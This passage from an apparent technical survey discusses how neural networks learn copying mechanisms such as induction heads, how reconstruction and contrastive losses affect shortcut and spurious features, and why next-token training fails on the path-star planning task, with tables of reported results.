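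2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final m produces a query for positions that come after an m. The key at t matches this query, so t gets a high score. If its score is 5 and the other four scores are 0, t gets about 97% of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the value at t to the final position, which raises the probability that the network outputs t.

The previous-token head is necessary because a head that only matched the current m to the earlier one would copy m, but the answer is the letter after the earlier m. The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so this mechanism requires at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models.

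The mechanism doesn't depend on which letters are involved, so it also works on random sequences the network has never seen. Because it relies on local context, it can pick the wrong place if m occurs several times with different letters after it. The matching heads in the letter-string network do a related job, although the letters they link may differ.

#### Practising on random vectors

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task that requires this kind of search. The input is a series of random vectors followed by a query that is correlated with one of them. The network has to output the vector that comes right after the match. All the vectors come from the same distribution and the position of the match is random, so the network can't solve the task by memorising answers or looking for an unusual vector.

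Gonon and colleagues tested networks with 2 to 32 layers and inputs of up to 1,024 vectors. The loss again plateaued and then dropped suddenly. Previous-token and induction heads appeared at the same time as the drop, always with the previous-token head in the earlier layer. Every transformer that solved the task had both kinds of head.

They then tested whether the heads were useful for other tasks. They froze the trained network's internal layers and retrained only its input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network had to classify a character after seeing a few labelled examples. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed by a network trained from scratch. Matching and copying can carry over to quite different data, although this task still consists largely of finding the most similar example and copying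 its label.

Gonon and colleagues also analysed a simplified version mathematically, with a fixed previous-token head and no noise. They proved that if training succeeds and meets some technical conditions, the gap between the right position's score and the other positions' scores grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of training steps. The four-position copying example has the same growth rate. Attention therefore concentrates on the right element, but ever more slowly. The proof doesn't explain the sudden drop in the full task, and in some experiments it was unclear whether the scores were approaching the predicted solution.

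### When copying leads to a positional rule

Copying practice doesn't always produce an induction head. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the network must copy the token that followed its first appearance. In the training sequences, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger.

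If this number, ℓ, is 3, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network could find the answer by matching the triggers, or by using the rule "from position T, read position (T + 1)/2", which always works in training. The rule fails when the gaps differ. With one filler token before the first trigger and five in the second gap, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3 and the rule reads position 5, which holds a filler token.

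Which solution the network learns depends on how varied the training distances are. Kawata and colleagues measure this with the *max-sum ratio*:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

Here q_ℓ is the proportion of training sequences with ℓ filler tokens in each gap. If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27.

The ratio compares the strength of the two solutions early in training. Each length strengthens a different positional link (from position 9 to position 5 when ℓ = 3, and from position 11 to position 6 when ℓ = 4), so the strongest link gets only the largest term, max(q_ℓ / ℓ). All lengths strengthen the same match between triggers, so that match gets the whole sum. Each term is divided by ℓ because attention starts out uniform, so a longer sequence gives each position a smaller push, as in the four-position example.

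Kawata and colleagues proved that training produces an induction head that works for all gaps if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different triggers. Above a second threshold, also proportional to 1/N, the network fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. More triggers make the condition stricter because the network learns a separate match for each one, while all the triggers share the same positional links.

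Making the gaps longer can lower the ratio much more efficiently than widening their range. With equally likely lengths, bringing R down to 0.2 takes every length from 1 to 83 if the shortest is ℓ = 1, but only the lengths 5 to 12 if the shortest is ℓ = 5. Longer sequences take more computation to process, though. If the threshold is exactly 1/N, the mix that needs the least computation uses each length from 1 to N with a frequency proportional to that length. With four triggers, the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the sequences.

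The proof covers a one-layer transformer trained with one large step on its values and another on its scores. Its input already includes the identity of the previous token, so it doesn't need a previous-token head. In experiments with an ordinary three-layer transformer, more varied distances again led to better accuracy on unequal gaps and fewer positional errors, but the transition was less sharp. The exact thresholds may not carry over to other networks. Still, anyone using a copying task to teach matching should vary the distances, or the network may learn to attend by position rather than by matching elements.

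### Abilities that do not need copying

Copying may also matter less for some abilities than researchers once thought. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in the training of language models, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models suddenly get better at *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions. They suggested that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, including on tasks that go beyond literal repetition, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

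Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by removing most of the training signal for copying. Their method, HAPAX, keeps the text unchanged but leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already appeared together in that text. For example, the second and third words of "public static void" count toward the loss the first time the phrase appears, but not when it appears again.

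The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter language models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but for one of them, HAPAX, they excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. To measure copying, they showed each model a random sequence of 25 tokens, repeated the first 24, and had it predict the last one. HAPAX's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Of 128 attention heads, 12 in the ordinary model but only one in HAPAX strongly matched repeated tokens at some point in training.

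After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model had an accuracy of 13.3% on the copying test, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. The smaller number of training tokens doesn't explain the difference, because a model with the same number of tokens excluded at random had an accuracy of 93.5%.

#### Results on new answers

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 *abstractive* tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of finding it in the input. For instance, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo". Each prompt contained five worked examples. In some tasks, such as sentiment classification, the right label might appear in one of these examples, so the researchers also tested prompts whose examples excluded that label. The table shows average accuracy.

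| Tasks | Ordinary, standard prompts | HAPAX, standard prompts | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classification of whole texts (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

With standard prompts, the two models were about equally accurate overall. Of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference, the HAPAX model did better on 13. When the prompts excluded the answer, it did better on 26 of 28. The two models acquired these abilities at similar points in training. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, with HAPAX ahead 25.2% to 23.0% on standard prompts.

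The prompts without the answer probably make the HAPAX model look better than it is. When the current token has appeared before, the loss counts only next tokens that did not follow it earlier. Training therefore rewards the model for avoiding repetition, and six of its ten strongest matching heads made the repeated token less likely. This gives the model an advantage when repeating any answer from the prompt is wrong. The word-form and translation tasks are a fairer comparison because excluding the answer barely changed the results, and HAPAX did better on both groups.

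The original measure of in-context learning may have exaggerated the role of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Later tokens are more likely to repeat earlier text, so a model improves suddenly on this measure when it learns to copy. When Şahin and colleagues left out the cases that copying could predict, the ordinary model improved gradually, much like the HAPAX model.

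#### Is copying a necessary step?

These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models must become good at copying before they can acquire abstractive abilities. HAPAX did not remove copying completely, so a small amount could still be necessary. A stricter version also excluded repetitions of similar tokens, bringing the total excluded to 52.5% of the training data, and reduced copying accuracy by 89%. That model averaged only 10.9% on standard prompts, but the stricter filter had also removed useful training signal unrelated to copying. The model still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model.

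Some of the remaining matching may come from previous-token heads, which are also useful for other purposes, such as combining parts of words. When the researchers gave an untrained model the output of a trained layer containing such a head, some of the model's later heads matched repeated tokens slightly, even though their weights were random. A network may therefore have the beginnings of an induction head without any copying practice.

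The results are very different for *extractive* tasks, where the answer is in the input. When asked for the first of three words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. On finding a person's name in a sentence, they scored 72.0% and 19.9%. Of the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly, the HAPAX model did worse on all but one.

Letter-string puzzles with a given alphabet are closer to these extractive tasks, since every letter of the answer appears in the input. The HAPAX results therefore don't contradict the finding that small networks learned the puzzles only with copying practice. Those networks also trained on a narrow set of puzzles, while the HAPAX model trained on 28.5 billion tokens of varied text, which could teach it to use its input in many other ways.

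## Adding a reconstruction loss to a classifier or an image-text matcher

A classifier can't copy its answer from the input. A photograph of a duck, for example, doesn't contain the word "waterbird" for an attention head to copy. For such networks, engineers can add a reconstruction task instead of a copying task.

### The procedure

As with the stars and moons, an *encoder* turns the input into a list of numbers h, from which one output predicts the label and another recovers the input. The joint loss now has a third term:

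L = L_main + λ L_rec + μ Σⱼ |hⱼ|

L_rec is the reconstruction loss, and the new term penalizes the absolute size of the numbers in h, with weight μ. Training shrinks numbers towards zero unless they reduce the other two terms by more than they add to the penalty. Without such a limit, a large encoder could store both features and use the core one for the reconstruction output and the spurious one for the main output. Making h shorter has a similar purpose.

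In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) used this kind of loss to fine-tune two pretrained transformers, BERT for text and ViT for images. They hid some of the words or image patches and trained the network to fill them in, as in pretraining. This second task used only the main task's training examples. They tried values of about 0.37, 1 and 2.72 for both λ and μ.

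### Worst-group accuracy on birds, sentences and comments

The researchers used three datasets with known spurious features:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of land birds and waterbirds, pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background usually matches the bird.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences. The network decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words.
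- Civilcomments has about 448,000 online comments. The network decides whether each is toxic, and the spurious features are mentions of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim or female.

They compared reconstruction with three other remedies. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. *Bitrate-constrained DRO* gives extra weight to groups with high losses, but allows only simple rules for defining those groups. *Group DRO* directly minimises the loss of the worst group, which requires a group label for every training example. Kulkarni and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because the other methods used group labels only in a validation set, to choose the best training run. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

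| Method | Civilcomments | MultiNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3% | 67.6% | 85.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.8% | 67.5% | 85.9% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 68.9% | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| Reconstruction with penalty | 68.2% | 69.7% | 87.5% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 78.0% | 93.9% |

Reconstruction closed about 80% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on Civilcomments, but only 20% on MultiNLI and 25% on Waterbirds. If each figure is an average of five runs, the gain over ordinary training is about four standard errors on Civilcomments, 2.4 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on Waterbirds. Reconstruction often differs from the two middle methods by less than the spread between runs, so we can't conclude from the table that it is better. For the two text datasets, Kulkarni and colleagues took several comparison figures from an earlier study instead of training those networks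 themselves.

They then removed the reconstruction task and the penalty in turn, using Waterbirds and a 5% sample of Civilcomments. "Groups known" means they chose the best run by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set, while "groups unknown" means they could use only average accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown | Comments, groups known | Comments, groups unknown |
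|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.4% | 80.1% | 67.4% | 51.6% |
| Penalty only | 86.4% | 82.0% | 66.3% | 51.6% |
| Reconstruction only | 85.3% | 80.1% | 68.5% | 58.3% |
| Both | 87.5% | 83.3% | 69.4% | 53.7% |

Reconstruction had no effect on Waterbirds without the penalty, but it helped by itself on the comments. When the groups in the comments were unknown, adding the penalty removed most of that gain. The combination was the only version to beat ordinary training in all four columns, as Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise, but the standard deviations in the last column are between four and seven points. Methods that target the worst group often lower average accuracy, but the combination raised it slightly, from 94.1% to 95.4% on Waterbirds when the groups were known.

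### Why reconstruction might favour core features

Kulkarni and colleagues motivate the method with a linear model. The label y and a spurious attribute s are each +1 or −1, and they usually agree in the training data. The core feature is y plus random noise with variance σ²_core, and the spurious feature is s plus random noise with variance σ²_spur. Their argument has four premises:

1. If the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature, a linear classifier tends to rely on the spurious one. They take this from earlier work by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues.
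2. Reconstruction has the opposite preference. Suppose that the network receives a feature with extra noise of variance σ²_noise and has to recover the original by multiplying by a weight. The best weight is (σ² + 1) / (σ² + 1 + σ²_noise), which is larger for the feature with more variance.
3. The shared representation is too limited to serve each task separately, so the two features compete for it.
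4. The reconstruction task has enough weight to decide this competition, but not so much that the network fails to learn the main task.

In the simulation, the core feature had a variance of 0.6, the spurious feature 0.1 and the extra noise 1. The best reconstruction weights are then 1.6/2.6 = 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1/2.1 = 0.52 for the spurious one. The difference is fairly small, so the argument has to rely heavily on the third premise.

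In the simulation, whether reconstruction helped depended on how tightly the weights were limited. The network had one shared weight for each of two features, and the researchers fixed the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adding reconstruction raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94% when the sum was 0.1, but lowered it from 48% to zero when the sum was 10.

The second premise is more open to doubt, because a spurious feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than low noise. In the earlier two-weight model, the spurious feature was easy to learn because it was three times as large as the core feature. Its variance was therefore nine times as large, so reconstruction would favour it too.

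### Keeping only one number

As a simple example of this problem, suppose the encoder can keep only one number, z. The core feature has variance 4, the spurious feature has variance 1, and for now the two are independent. If z stores the core feature, the reconstruction recovers it exactly and predicts the spurious feature's average, so the mean squared error is 1. If z stores the spurious feature, the error is 4, and if z stores an equal mixture of the two, the error is 1.6. The reconstruction loss alone therefore leads the encoder to keep the core feature.

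Now swap the variances. By the same calculation, reconstruction keeps the spurious feature and throws the core feature away. The label never enters the calculation, so reconstruction preserves whichever feature varies most. (This is principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data.)

Adding the main task doesn't necessarily prevent this. Let the core feature equal y, and let the spurious feature equal 2y in 90% of the training examples and −2y in the other 10%. The variances are again 1 and 4. Both outputs are linear functions of z, and both losses are squared errors. The table shows the best z for different values of λ.

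| λ | Spurious weight in z (core weight = 1) | z when y = +1 and the features disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | −1.17 |
| Very large | 2.31 | −3.62 |

When the network trains only on the main task, the best solution uses only the core feature and gets every example right. Once λ exceeds 1/3, z has the wrong sign whenever the features disagree, so the network gets all of those examples wrong. Here the reconstruction task has created a shortcut that the main task didn't have. If the encoder could keep two numbers, it could store both features, which would remove this harm but also any pressure to prefer the core feature.

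Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, analysed the same kind of joint loss for any number of features. They proved that as λ grows, the best linear solution moves continuously from ordinary regression on the labels to principal component analysis. They then measured how much the directions with the most variance reveal about the labels of real images.

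On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, a classifier trained on only the highest-variance directions, which together explain 90% of the variance in the pixels, reached 45% accuracy. Another classifier, trained on the lowest-variance directions, reached 55%, even though these explained only about 20% of the variance. Reconstruction and classification mostly needed the same directions for images without backgrounds, but the mismatch grew for images with backgrounds, higher resolution or more classes. This is discouraging for Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious feature and probably accounts for much of the variance.

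A low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that an encoder has kept the information the label depends on. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, Balestriero and LeCun found that networks with the same reconstruction error ranged in classification accuracy from 50% to almost 90%. Adding a label output during training raised accuracy without worsening the reconstructions, because the details that distinguish the classes contribute so little to the pixel error.

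#### Noise and masking

How researchers corrupt the input also matters. If they add equally strong Gaussian noise to both features in the one-number example, the feature that had more variance still has more, so reconstruction keeps the same one. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, in linear networks with a bottleneck, such noise never improves the representation for any classification task.

Hiding parts of the input can change which directions the encoder keeps, because the network has to predict the hidden parts from the visible ones. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, this helped on datasets where reconstruction and classification needed different directions, such as CIFAR-100. On handwritten Arabic digits, where both tasks already needed the same directions, hiding patches larger than a single pixel was harmful. The best patch size also varied between datasets.

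Kulkarni and colleagues used Gaussian noise in their linear argument but hid words and patches in their experiments on real data, so the argument doesn't explain the experimental gains very well. To fill in a hidden patch, a network needs to represent the rest of whatever the patch covers, whether that is a bird or a lake.

#### The role of pretraining

Two further experiments suggest a more modest explanation. First, the gains depended on pretraining. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from scratch, with the groups known, reconstruction and the penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 12.0%, compared with 10.1% for ordinary training and 49.9% for Just Train Twice. They suggest that a few thousand pictures are too few for a model to learn to fill in hidden patches, so the reconstruction task can't constrain the classification task.

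The other experiment replaced reconstruction with SimCLR, a task in which the network decides whether two altered images come from the same original. On Waterbirds, this did about as well (87.2%, compared with 87.5% for reconstruction). Any suitable second task might therefore help by stopping fine-tuning from discarding useful features that the pretrained network already had, and reconstruction may have no special tendency to promote core features. The choice of task still matters. On the comments, training BERT to predict the next word instead of hidden words gave 67.3%, no better than ordinary training.

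### Matching images with captions

Reconstruction has a clearer role in networks that match images with captions, because their usual training task rewards them for ignoring much of the input. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. One encoder turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes each image's vector more similar to its own caption's vector and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

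The usual *contrastive loss* for one image, called InfoNCE, is

L_con = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the image's similarity to its own caption, each s⁻ is the image's similarity to another caption, and τ is a number called the temperature. The expression in square brackets is the softmax function from the attention formula. If τ is 0.1, s⁺ is 0.9 and three other captions each have a similarity of 0.5, the correct caption gets a weight of 95% and the loss is only 0.05.

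Suppose only one picture in the batch shows a kitten and only its caption mentions a kitten. The encoders can match this pair by representing only "kitten". The colour of the kitten's blanket and the toy beside it would also help identify the pair, but the loss is already close to zero without them. This is called *feature suppression*, and it resembles gradient starvation in a classifier.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, define an encoder as suppressing a feature if its output vectors have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. They studied idealised data with evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of non-matching examples. They proved that, for any feature, one encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses it and another distinguishes all its values. Minimising the loss more thoroughly therefore can't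 guarantee that an encoder learns a particular feature.

Lowering the contrastive loss can even make an encoder worse at recognising some features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. In another test, they placed handwritten digits on top of photographs. Encoders with a lower loss recognised the digits better but the photographed objects worse.

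A medical example from November 2026 shows the same pattern. Several radiology reports in a batch may fit one X-ray equally well, but the contrastive loss counts only one as correct. If four reports fit and the network gives each a weight of 25%, the loss still pushes it to raise the weight of the official one, which only medically irrelevant details can distinguish from the others. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026), a model's attention drifted from the heart to markers and devices late in training, and its accuracy at locating enlarged hearts fell from 39.4% to 21.3% while the training loss continued to fall.

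#### Changing the comparison

One remedy is to make the matching harder. When Robinson and colleagues lowered the temperature or chose more similar non-matching examples, the encoders learned more about shape and texture but less about colour. They proved that when all the examples in a comparison share a feature, the best encoder suppresses that feature because it can't help to tell them apart, which makes such a trade-off likely. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) argues, from work on audio, that the composition of the batch determines which attribute a model learns at all.

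To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed *implicit feature modification*, which shifts the vectors during training to weaken whatever currently distinguishes the right match. For vectors of length one, a shift of size ε lowers s⁺ by ε and raises every s⁻ by ε. In the numerical example, a shift of 0.1 changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.6, and the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.34. The network can then reduce the loss by using additional features. Training minimises the ordinary and the modified loss together.

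### Reconstructing the caption's meaning

A reconstruction loss doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch. Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke (2022), in *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval*, considered three things to reconstruct. They rejected the image's pixels because most of that detail is irrelevant to matching captions. If the model reconstructs the caption's words instead, a decoder that predicts each word from the caption vector and the words before it can learn common phrases and largely ignore the vector.

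In *latent target decoding*, a small decoder reconstructs a summary of the caption's meaning. This summary is a vector that Sentence-BERT, a separate, already trained language model, produces from the caption. The decoder predicts the vector from the caption encoder's output, and the reconstruction loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors. The decoder predicts the whole vector at once, so it has no earlier words to rely on.

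The method changes the image encoder only indirectly. If the subject and the other details each make up half of the caption vector's squared length, an image vector that represents only the subject can reach a similarity of at most 0.71. To exceed that, the image encoder has to represent other details too. But a similarity of 0.71 may be enough to pick out the right caption, in which case training only weakly pushes the encoder to represent them.

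Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke also replaced the fixed weight λ with a target for the reconstruction loss, η:

L = L_con + λ (L_rec / η − 1)

During training, λ rises while the reconstruction loss is above η and falls towards zero once the loss drops below η, so reconstruction stops influencing the encoder when it is good enough. The table gives the percentage of images for which small networks, each trained on one of two standard datasets, ranked a correct caption first.

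| Training | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Caption's words, fixed weight | 45.7% | 32.7% |
| Caption's words, target | 36.6% | 28.4% |
| Sentence-BERT vector, fixed weight | 46.1% | 34.2% |
| Sentence-BERT vector, target | 49.6% | 36.0% |

Only the Sentence-BERT vector with a target clearly helped. A stricter target wasn't always better, since 0.15 gave better retrieval on MS-COCO than 0.1 or 0.05. The contrastive loss was almost the same throughout training in all versions, so it couldn't be used to detect that some of them had learned less useful features. Comparing a target with a fixed weight is somewhat unfair here because Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke tried several targets but only one fixed weight. The experiment also had no planted shortcut, so they could infer feature suppression only from how well the networks retrieved captions.

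### Planting numbers in the pairs

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) ran the missing test. They gave every image a unique number, which they drew across the top in handwritten digits and added to the end of the image's captions. A photograph of a baseball player and its caption both contained 101992. A network can match every pair by reading the number, even though the number has nothing to do with what the image shows.

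They fine-tuned CLIP and also trained VSE++, a much smaller model, from scratch. Both matched the test images and captions perfectly when the numbers were present. Without them, VSE++ scored almost zero, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions lowered scores little or not at all. The drop therefore came from the numbers matching across image and caption, not from the digits covering part of the image.

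They also varied how informative the numbers were by drawing them at random from smaller or larger ranges. Giving every pair the same number did not harm CLIP. As the range grew, more pairs in a batch had a unique number, and both models did worse when tested without the numbers.

The next table shows how much latent target decoding helped. The score is the sum of six retrieval percentages, so its maximum is 600. All the tests used images and captions without numbers. The last two columns give the share of the lost score that each remedy recovered. Implicit feature modification was measured against its own comparison runs.

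| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | Recovered by latent target decoding | Recovered by implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 26% | 55% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 25% | 26% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 67% | 0% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 19% | 0% |

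The VSE++ results are the strongest evidence in this group of studies that reconstruction can make a network learn something it would otherwise ignore. With the contrastive loss alone, the small model learned almost nothing but the numbers. Adding latent target decoding recovered two-thirds of the lost score on Flickr30k, but less than a fifth on MS-COCO. Implicit feature modification did not help VSE++, perhaps because weakening the influence of the numbers helps only if the encoder has begun to represent something else. It worked at least as well as reconstruction for CLIP, which already represented a great deal before fine-tuning.

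Neither method removed the shortcut. The planted numbers still identified every pair in training, so training did not penalize the encoders for using them. Without planted numbers, latent target decoding made no difference to CLIP and improved VSE++ by 7 to 11 points out of 600. Bleeker and colleagues suggest that CLIP had already learned the features that reconstruction would add during pretraining, or that those features didn't matter for retrieval.

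### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work is consistent with the view that reconstruction protects some information but doesn't determine which features a network uses. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) tested networks on images that each had a different meaningless watermark. SimCLR, a contrastive method, did substantially worse with the watermarks. A masked autoencoder, which only fills in hidden patches, lost much less accuracy. The study compared reconstruction with a contrastive loss but didn't combine them. Robinson and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to combine the two, which protected some features but weakened others.

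Reconstruction can also damage a model that already matches images and captions well. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports results for GenHancer, which refines CLIP through reconstruction alone. On MS-COCO, the original CLIP had a correct caption among its first five choices for 79.2% of images, and GenHancer lowered this to 61.4%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a simple set of photographs in ten classes, fell from 95.6% to 73.7%. When the researchers added a contrastive signal to the reconstruction, the scores were 79.3% on MS-COCO and 95.6% on CIFAR-10. The main task therefore has to stay in the loss while the encoder learns to reconstruct.

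Some developers now combine the two losses in large retrieval systems. *Douyin Multimodal Embedding Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose image and video vectors can be decoded into text that keeps the gist of the content and drops surface detail. This is evidence that the vectors contain the content, but not that the model would ignore a planted number.

Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, applied reconstruction to a natural shortcut. CLIP often matches captions to images by the objects named, ignoring how those objects are related. For a picture of a horse eating grass, it may score "the grass is eating the horse" higher than the correct caption. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 examples with a contrastive loss that already included misleading captions. Adding a reconstruction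 loss raised average accuracy on five tests of such relationships from 62.2% to 63.9%.

They reconstructed the words of a caption, which hadn't worked for Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke. Unlike those three, they used a decoder that was already trained and kept it fixed, so it couldn't adapt to the phrases in the dataset. They also gave the reconstruction loss a low weight. In their full method, which also trains the encoder to give paraphrases similar vectors, average accuracy was 63.8% without reconstruction, 64.1% with a weight of 0.1 and 61.8% with a weight of 2.

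The choice of which caption to reconstruct also mattered. Kwon and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct a different caption of the same image. When they had it reconstruct the original caption instead, accuracy on a paraphrase test gradually fell during training, and the vectors for captions with the same meaning moved apart. The encoder was increasingly storing the exact wording, which is enough to reproduce a caption but can differ completely between two descriptions of the same scene.

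## When easily copied answer tokens are the shortcut

A language model can often produce most of an answer by copying text it already has, much like an encoder that stores a caption's exact wording. In the puzzle below, networks learned to copy three of the four answer tokens perfectly but could only guess the important one.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task as a very simple test of planning. Several arms lead out from one start node and never meet. The network receives a list of all the connections, or edges, in random order, followed by the start node and the node at the end of one arm, which is the goal. It then has to write the path from the start to the goal. (This is the star-shaped puzzle on which the margin penalty of Yang and colleagues gave only a small gain with five arms.)

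Take five arms of four nodes each, with random numbers as names:

- 7 → 31 → 12 → 58 → 4
- 7 → 90 → 66 → 3 → 45
- 7 → 18 → 27 → 71 → 52
- 7 → 64 → 9 → 83 → 20
- 7 → 36 → 50 → 15 → 77

If the goal is 52, the answer is 7, 18, 27, 71, 52. The question contains the start node, which leaves four nodes to predict. The list has 20 edges, such as "27 71" and "7 18", each with the node nearer the start first. The easy way to solve the puzzle is to begin at 52, find the edge that ends there, and work back through 71 and 27 to 18. Only one edge leads into each node, so there is never a choice to make.

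Language models normally train with *teacher forcing*, which means that they predict each token while seeing the correct preceding tokens, whatever they would have written themselves. For the four answer nodes r₁ to r₄, the loss is

L = −¼ Σᵢ ln p(rᵢ | question, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here "question" includes the edge list. The table shows the loss of a network that follows edges but ignores the goal.

| Node to predict | Preceding node | Where the network can find the answer | Loss |
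|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7 | By working back from 52 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| 27 | 18 | In the edge "18 27" | 0 |
| 71 | 27 | In the edge "27 71" | 0 |
| 52 | 71 | In the edge "71 52", or in the question | 0 |

Five edges begin with 7, so this network gives each of the five possible first nodes a probability of 1/5. Its average loss is 1.61/4, or 0.40. With teacher forcing, it gets 80% of the nodes right. But when it writes a path by itself, it picks the wrong arm four times out of five and follows that arm to the end, so 20% of its paths are correct. A network that gave every correct node a probability of 67% would have the same average loss, so you can't tell from the average that all the error is at the first node.

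### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large, which had already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a recurrent network. They tested the networks on new graphs with the same number and length of arms. On graphs with five arms of four nodes, the networks got between 19.1% and 20.2% of the paths right, about what guessing would give. They fitted the training graphs perfectly, so they had presumably memorised the first nodes of those paths.

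Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the failure in two steps. In the first, the network learns to copy the later nodes from the edge list, which they call the *Clever Hans cheat*, after the horse that took its answers from the questioner. Something like an induction head is enough for this. At 18, it finds the edge that begins with 18 and copies the node that follows. Once the network can do this, the later nodes produce no more error for it to learn a harder rule from, as in gradient starvation.

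Second, the first node alone gives too little guidance. To get from 52 to 18, the network has to chain three lookups. If it has ten candidate operations for each, only one of the 1,000 combinations is right. A combination with two correct operations still gives the wrong node, so the loss doesn't fall as the network gets closer. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path. This argument is weaker for the path-star task itself, where all three lookups are the same operation. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network biased toward repeating one operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

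They confirmed the shortcut by giving the trained networks one of the five possible first nodes, chosen at random. In at least 99.5% of cases, the networks followed the arm from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

In the path-star task, the mistake comes at the first step. When given the correct first node, the small transformer rarely went wrong afterwards, even on paths of 40 nodes. This rules out a more familiar criticism of language models as the explanation, which is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, about 87% of its 200-token answers will contain at least one mistake.

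The cheat differs from the shortcuts in earlier sections in two ways. First, these networks fail even on new graphs of the kind they trained on, whereas a classifier that relies on grass does well on new photographs of the usual kind. Second, following an edge is a correct way to find the second, third and fourth nodes, and it does harm only because those nodes no longer help the network learn to find the first.

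### Reversing or hiding the answer

To test this explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan changed what the networks had to output and what input they received while producing it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on graphs with five arms of four nodes each.

| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path written in reverse | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
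| Preceding answer nodes hidden | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| First node only | not tested | 18.9% | not tested |

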